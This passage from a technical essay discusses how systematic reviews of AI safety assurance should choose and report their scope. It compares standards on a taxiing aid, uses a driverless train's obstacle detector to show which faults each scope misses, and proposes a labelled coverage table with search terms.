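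The complaint about missing detail is fair, but the lack of detail is partly what keeps such a standard useful when techniques change. UL 4600 still covers a vehicle that uses a new kind of network or combines networks with rules. However, assessors have few fixed criteria for judging the evidence. Two competent assessors could reach different conclusions about the same vehicle, and a small company would find it hard to predict either conclusion.

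### The taxiing aid under each text

The next table compares how each text would treat the three parts of the aid based only on their type of AI, leaving aside that ISO's work and UL 4600 are not aviation standards.

| Text | Camera network on an FPGA | Rule base in software | Brake software |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act definition | AI | AI if it reasons from its rules | Not AI |
| EASA's proposed rules | Covered | Left for a later extension | Existing software rules |
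| EASA's Proposed Issue 03 | Covered | Covered | Existing software rules |
| ED-324/ARP6983 draft | Covered | No specific process | Existing software standards |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 drafts | Covered in detail | Covered mainly in general terms | IEC 61508 |
| UL 4600 | Part of the whole safety case | Part of the whole safety case | Part of the whole safety case |

The camera network is in scope in every row, even when it is put on a chip. Its developer mostly lacks methods for connecting AI guidance to hardware standards. The rule base is in scope in some rows but not others, and in two rows its status depends on whether it reasons or only executes instructions.

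This gives the aircraft maker a reason to change the label. A programmer could rewrite the twelve cases in the knowledge base as ordinary if-then statements. The taxiing aid would behave exactly as before, but its rules would now look like a traditional program, which the maker could assure under established standards without waiting for EASA. This is reasonable for such a small rule base. But a tool could also convert 5,000 linked rules into ordinary code overnight, and any gaps and conflicts in the rules would remain.

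## How should a review choose and report its scope?

Reviewers can choose which parts of a field to cover, unlike an aircraft maker, which has to assure every part of its product. No team can read everything closely, so every scope gives up some breadth or depth. Kitchenham, Madeyski and Budgen explain in *SEGRESS* (2022) that software engineers based their guidelines for systematic reviews on medical ones, so much of the medical advice on scope also applies to reviews of AI.

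### Five possible scopes

Machine learning in software is the easiest scope to cover in depth. The papers share a vocabulary, and reviewers can ask the same detailed questions of each one, as Zhang and Li did with their nine safety properties. The results are also easier to compare, because many researchers test their networks on the same image collections. *Determining the scope of the review and the questions it will address* (Thomas, Kneale and colleagues, 2024) lists manageability and ease of reading among the advantages of a narrow scope, though its advice is for reviews of medical treatments.

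If reviewers add every other AI technique that runs as software, the review also covers rule bases and Bayesian networks. Reviewers can check whether a method works across techniques, for example by comparing how well logic solvers find gaps in rules and unsafe outputs in neural networks. But they also have to search older literature, including technical reports such as the nuclear industry's guidelines.

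The broadest scope covers every technique, whether it runs as a program or a circuit. Its main advantage is that one team looks for errors that specialists in a single field could miss, such as a badly chosen scale when engineers convert a network to 8 bits. But the evidence is much less uniform. A chip designer may report the share of bit flips that change an answer, while a safety engineer reports hazards. Thomas and colleagues warn that readers may struggle with a large review that has no clear reason for its variety. They add that a broad review can ask narrow questions. A review of all drugs that prevent blood clots can compare particular drugs without averaging all the results, and a review of all AI could report on rule bases and accelerators separately.

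A team could instead start from a safety function, such as detecting an obstacle and stopping the train in time, and include any technology that contributes to it. This is close to what an assessor needs, and it lets reviewers compare a neural network with a conventional lidar algorithm that does the same job.

Several teams could also write narrow reviews that share a table. Thomas and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which an overview summarises a series of narrow reviews. Each team could search in its specialists' vocabulary and update its review as often as its field required, which would be more often for machine learning than for rule checking. But readers would have to consult several documents, and the teams would have to agree on categories before they start, or their results wouldn't fit into one table. McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues, in *Defining the criteria for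 including studies and how they will be grouped*, advise reviewers to settle their groupings in the protocol, the written plan for a review.

### How much work a broad scope takes

The review by Silva Neto and colleagues gives a rough idea of the workload. They screened 5,090 publications, discarded 4,112 and read 329 in full, about 6.5% of the total.

If screening a publication takes one minute and reading one in full takes two hours, the screening would take about 85 hours and the reading 658. These times are invented, but reading would still take most of the effort even if the true times were quite different. A second person could independently repeat all the screening in another 85 hours, which seems a reasonable amount of time to spend on catching mistakes.

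Based on these figures, leaving out knowledge-based systems would save little time, because few of the high-quality papers concerned them. Adding hardware properly would probably add more time than that would save. If the extra search terms returned 4,000 publications and 3% of them needed a full reading, the team would need about 67 extra hours for screening and 240 for reading, increasing the total time by 41%.

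Limiting a review to one application doesn't necessarily make the search small. *A Systematic Literature Review About the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* covers only the safety of autonomous vehicles, but its search returned 4,870 papers, of which the reviewers selected 59. The reviewers had almost as many papers to screen as Silva Neto and colleagues, who accepted work from any industry.

Reviewers of social programmes often use an evidence and gap map, a table that shows which combinations of, say, programme and outcome researchers have studied. *Guidance for producing a Campbell evidence and gap map* (White, Albers and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a team typically screens 2,000 to 5,000 studies for a review but may screen 15,000 to 30,000 for a map. The search by Silva Neto and colleagues was the size of a large ordinary review, although its scope was as broad as a map's. One reason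 it was no larger is that they adjusted their search terms partly to keep the number of results feasible. The comparison is loose because the fields differ, but a thorough search for every technique and implementation could easily return several times as many publications.

A map takes less work per study because it shows which studies exist, not what they found. A team could therefore map all types of AI and then read closely about one or two. White and colleagues still expect a map to take 6 to 12 months. Khalil, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology for mapping reviews, evidence maps, and gap maps*, add that a large literature is not enough reason to choose a map. A map suits a broad, exploratory question, but an engineer who wants to know whether a method works needs a review based on a close reading of the papers.

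### Four faults on the train

The driverless train's obstacle detector shows what each scope leaves out. Suppose its engineers have added a monitor that checks the camera network's output using the same camera. Four things could then go wrong:

- **Perception error:** the network mistakes a person in a dark coat for a shadow.
- **Rule conflict:** one rule orders the train to brake while another keeps its speed.
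- **Memory fault:** a flipped bit in a stored value stops the network from ever reporting people.
- **Shared sensor fault:** condensation on the lens hides the person from both the network and the monitor.

The table assumes that each review team searches competently for everything its stated scope includes.

| Scope | Perception error | Rule conflict | Memory fault | Shared sensor fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
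| Machine learning in software | Examined | Unexamined | Unexamined | Unexamined |
| All AI techniques in software | Examined | Examined | Unexamined | Unexamined |
| All techniques and implementations | Examined | Examined | Examined | Unexamined unless the team also studies combinations |
| Safety function, whatever the technique | Examined | Examined | Examined | Examined |
| Narrow reviews with a common table | Examined | Examined if one review covers rules | Examined if one review covers circuits | Unexamined unless the table has a line for shared faults |

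Even "examined" needs some qualification. A review of machine learning in software could explain why the network misses people in dark coats, but it might not cover people the network began to miss only after engineers converted it for the FPGA. It could also discuss how the network copes with a misted lens, but would probably not discuss how often the monitor fails at the same moment. In the earlier example, a shared camera fault made joint failures eleven times as common.

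The shared fault is easy to overlook because the camera isn't AI, so a team could work through every technique and every kind of chip without considering it. A scope based on the safety function includes it because the camera and the monitor both help stop the train.

A scope based on function is the hardest to search. Researchers who flip bits in an image classifier may not mention trains or obstacles, and the nuclear industry's guidelines on expert systems weren't written for railways. A search for "obstacle detection" would find many papers on perception errors but could miss most of the useful work on rule conflicts and memory faults. A team that chooses this scope should use the function to decide what is relevant, then break the system into parts and search for each part using the terms common in its field.

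*Landscape of AI safety concerns*, which describes work on a real train project, explicitly focuses on systematic problems rather than on faults that engineers model with probabilities, so a flipped bit is outside its focus. Its case study covers a network that detects the track and must withstand conditions such as dust and droplets on the lens. The case study considers only that component, so it does not test whether the same droplet would also affect another. The paper uses "AI" and "machine learning" interchangeably. A footnote explains that the method is not limited to machine learning, but a reader responsible for a rule base could easily miss it.

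### What the existing checklists ask for

Reviewers already have good checklists for describing a search. PRISMA 2020, the main one for medical reviews, has 27 items. Kitchenham and colleagues adapted it for software engineering because other researchers had found that many reviews in the field left out essential information. Their version requires a team to justify any limits on dates, languages or sources, and to publish its full search strategy, including any method used to check how complete the search was.

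The checklist also requires most kinds of review to list their near-misses, the studies that met many but not all of the inclusion rules. This is optional for mapping studies, which only classify the research on a subject.

PRISMA-ScR is the version of PRISMA for scoping reviews, which survey the research on a broad question. It has 20 essential items and two optional ones on judging the quality of the evidence, according to *Undertaking a scoping review*. *Scoping reviews* points out that PRISMA-ScR is a checklist for reporting a review, not a guide to conducting one. A team could complete every item and still use search terms that miss all the research on AI chips. The rules for gap maps have been less settled. EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for systematic reviews* lists a PRISMA extension for them, dated 2023.

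Neither PRISMA 2020 nor the software engineering version has a specific item for reporting which categories reviewers didn't search, only a general item on the limitations of the review process. This omission is serious for AI safety because readers can't tell whether a missing type of AI has no assurance methods or nobody looked for them. A table with a label in every cell would fix most of the problem.

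### A table with a label in every cell

The team should name the technique and the implementation separately, as the earlier six-cell table does. Each cell needs one label for systematic faults and another for random ones, because a review might cover bit flips in a neural network chip without covering conversion errors. That makes twelve labels, plus a thirteenth for faults that several parts share.

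More detail would make the table useless, because twelve techniques, five kinds of chip and two kinds of fault would give 120 cells, most of them empty. White and colleagues recommend "a few big holes rather than many small holes". They also recommend categories that cover the whole subject without overlapping, and a dictionary that defines each label with an example from a real study. Reviewers of AI would need an extra category for papers that do not specify the technique or where it runs.

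Next, the team writes search terms for each part of the table and publishes them. The terms below are only a starting point:

| Part of the table | Terms for the technique and implementation | Terms for assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, program | "machine learning", "neural network" | "safety case", "hazard analysis", robustness, verification |
| Knowledge, program | "expert system", "rule-based", "knowledge base" | "verification and validation", consistency, completeness |
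| Learned, circuit | "neural network" with FPGA, accelerator or "programmable logic" | reliability, resilience, "fault tolerance", "fault injection", "soft error" |
| Knowledge, circuit | "fuzzy logic" or "rule-based" with FPGA, chip or circuit | reliability, resilience, "fault tolerance", verification |
| Both | "neuro-fuzzy", neurosymbolic, "hybrid AI", with and without the terms for circuits | All of the above |
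| Shared faults | "simplex architecture", "safety monitor", redundancy | "common cause failure", "dependent failure" |

Chip researchers use "soft error" (a bit flip that leaves the hardware undamaged) and "resilience" far more than "safety case", so a search without those two terms would miss many relevant papers. Silva Neto and colleagues avoided "reliability" because it brought in irrelevant papers. Requiring a term for AI and a term for hardware in the same abstract would remove many of those.

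The published search should include the words that exclude a paper, such as "stock" in the search by Silva Neto and colleagues.

The team should then test the search on papers that people outside the team already know. The test should exclude papers that helped the team choose its terms, because the search will find those anyway. If the search returns nine of ten test papers, the terms are probably adequate, but if it returns only two, the team needs better terms or other databases. Better terms won't find technical reports, such as the nuclear guidelines, that the databases leave out.

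After screening, every cell gets one of three labels:

- **Covered:** the team found at least one study that offers an assurance method for this combination. The cell should give the number of studies.
- **Searched and empty:** the team used suitable terms, tested them and found no such study.
- **Not searched:** the team used no suitable terms, or the terms failed the test.

No known papers belong in an empty cell, so the team can test its search with near-misses, which are papers on the same technology that don't cover safety assurance. If a search for fuzzy-logic chips returns thirty papers on designing them and none on assuring their safety, the empty cell is evidence of a gap in the research. If the search returns no papers on fuzzy-logic chips at all, the search terms probably failed. Reviewers should therefore list the near-misses for every empty cell, even in a mapping study.

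Sometimes a team's search returns several thousand extra papers and the team decides not to read them. The review should then use the label "not searched" and give the number of papers in a note, because nobody has checked whether they contain a method.

The labels should reflect the studies a team found and not the scope it announced. White and colleagues discuss the same problem with gap maps. If mapmakers place a review on the map according to its stated criteria, it can appear in cells for which it found no studies, and users have been surprised or annoyed by this. Applied to systematic faults in the review by Silva Neto and colleagues, the labels might look like this:

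| How the behaviour is obtained | Program | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from data | Covered | Not searched |
| Stated as knowledge | Covered, mostly for probabilistic models | Not searched |
| Both | Covered | Not searched |

The reviewers could fairly object to the right-hand column, since their search could have found some papers on AI chips. Checking whether the search finds known papers on that topic would settle this. For the review by Tambon and colleagues, the cell for learned programs would be marked "covered" and the other five "not searched", as the review's title suggests.

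If several narrow reviews feed a common table, an empty cell then means only that no review covers the topic. Researchers may still have published dozens of studies on it. White and colleagues distinguish such "gaps in evidence synthesis" from "gaps in evidence". Reviews from other fields should also count towards filling a cell. For example, the hardware reliability review by Ahmadilivani and colleagues could fill the cell for random faults in learned circuits, with a note that it assesses reliability but does not make a safety argument.

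### When a narrow scope is right

A narrow review can still be complete. *Guidelines for performing Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (Kitchenham and Charters, 2007) defines a systematic review as a way of evaluating and interpreting all the available research on a particular question, topic or phenomenon. If the question is how to check a neural network's training data, papers on expert systems are irrelevant, so leaving them out improves the review.

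A narrow scope is therefore right when readers have a narrow decision to make, such as how the train's camera network should be trained. It also suits a team that needs to compare methods in detail, or one that can direct readers to good reviews of the other types. It is a poor choice for a review that assessors will use to judge a whole product, since they would still have to find out about the other parts.

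Reviewers might also choose a narrow scope to get the result they want, as Thomas and colleagues warn. For instance, a team that wanted to report steady progress could drop hardware after finding that few hardware papers offered a usable method. A protocol published before the search makes this easier to detect, but Khalil and colleagues report that more than 70% of the mapping reviews they had examined earlier included no protocol. Thomas and colleagues accept that a question may have to change as reviewers learn more, but they want reviewers to document the change and consider whether results they had already seen influenced it.

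A review with a narrow question may find almost no evidence. Thomas and colleagues suggest planning for this by allowing a broader grouping, such as any antioxidant in place of vitamin C. A team reviewing fuzzy-logic chips could plan to include all AI built as circuits if it found fewer than, say, five studies. It would then have to report that most of its evidence came from neural networks, which may fail in different ways from fuzzy-logic chips.

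Whatever the reason for a narrow scope, the review should name the types of AI and the faults it leaves out, and avoid suggesting that no methods exist for them. For machine learning in software, a suitable statement would be:

The search covered methods for assuring machine learning that runs as software. It did not cover systems based on written rules, AI built as a circuit, random hardware faults, or faults that several components share. Methods for these may exist, and anyone assessing a complete system will need other sources to find them.

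A review should state its scope in the abstract as well as the methods section, because many engineers will decide from the abstract whether the review can help them. The title should include "machine learning" if the review covers only that.
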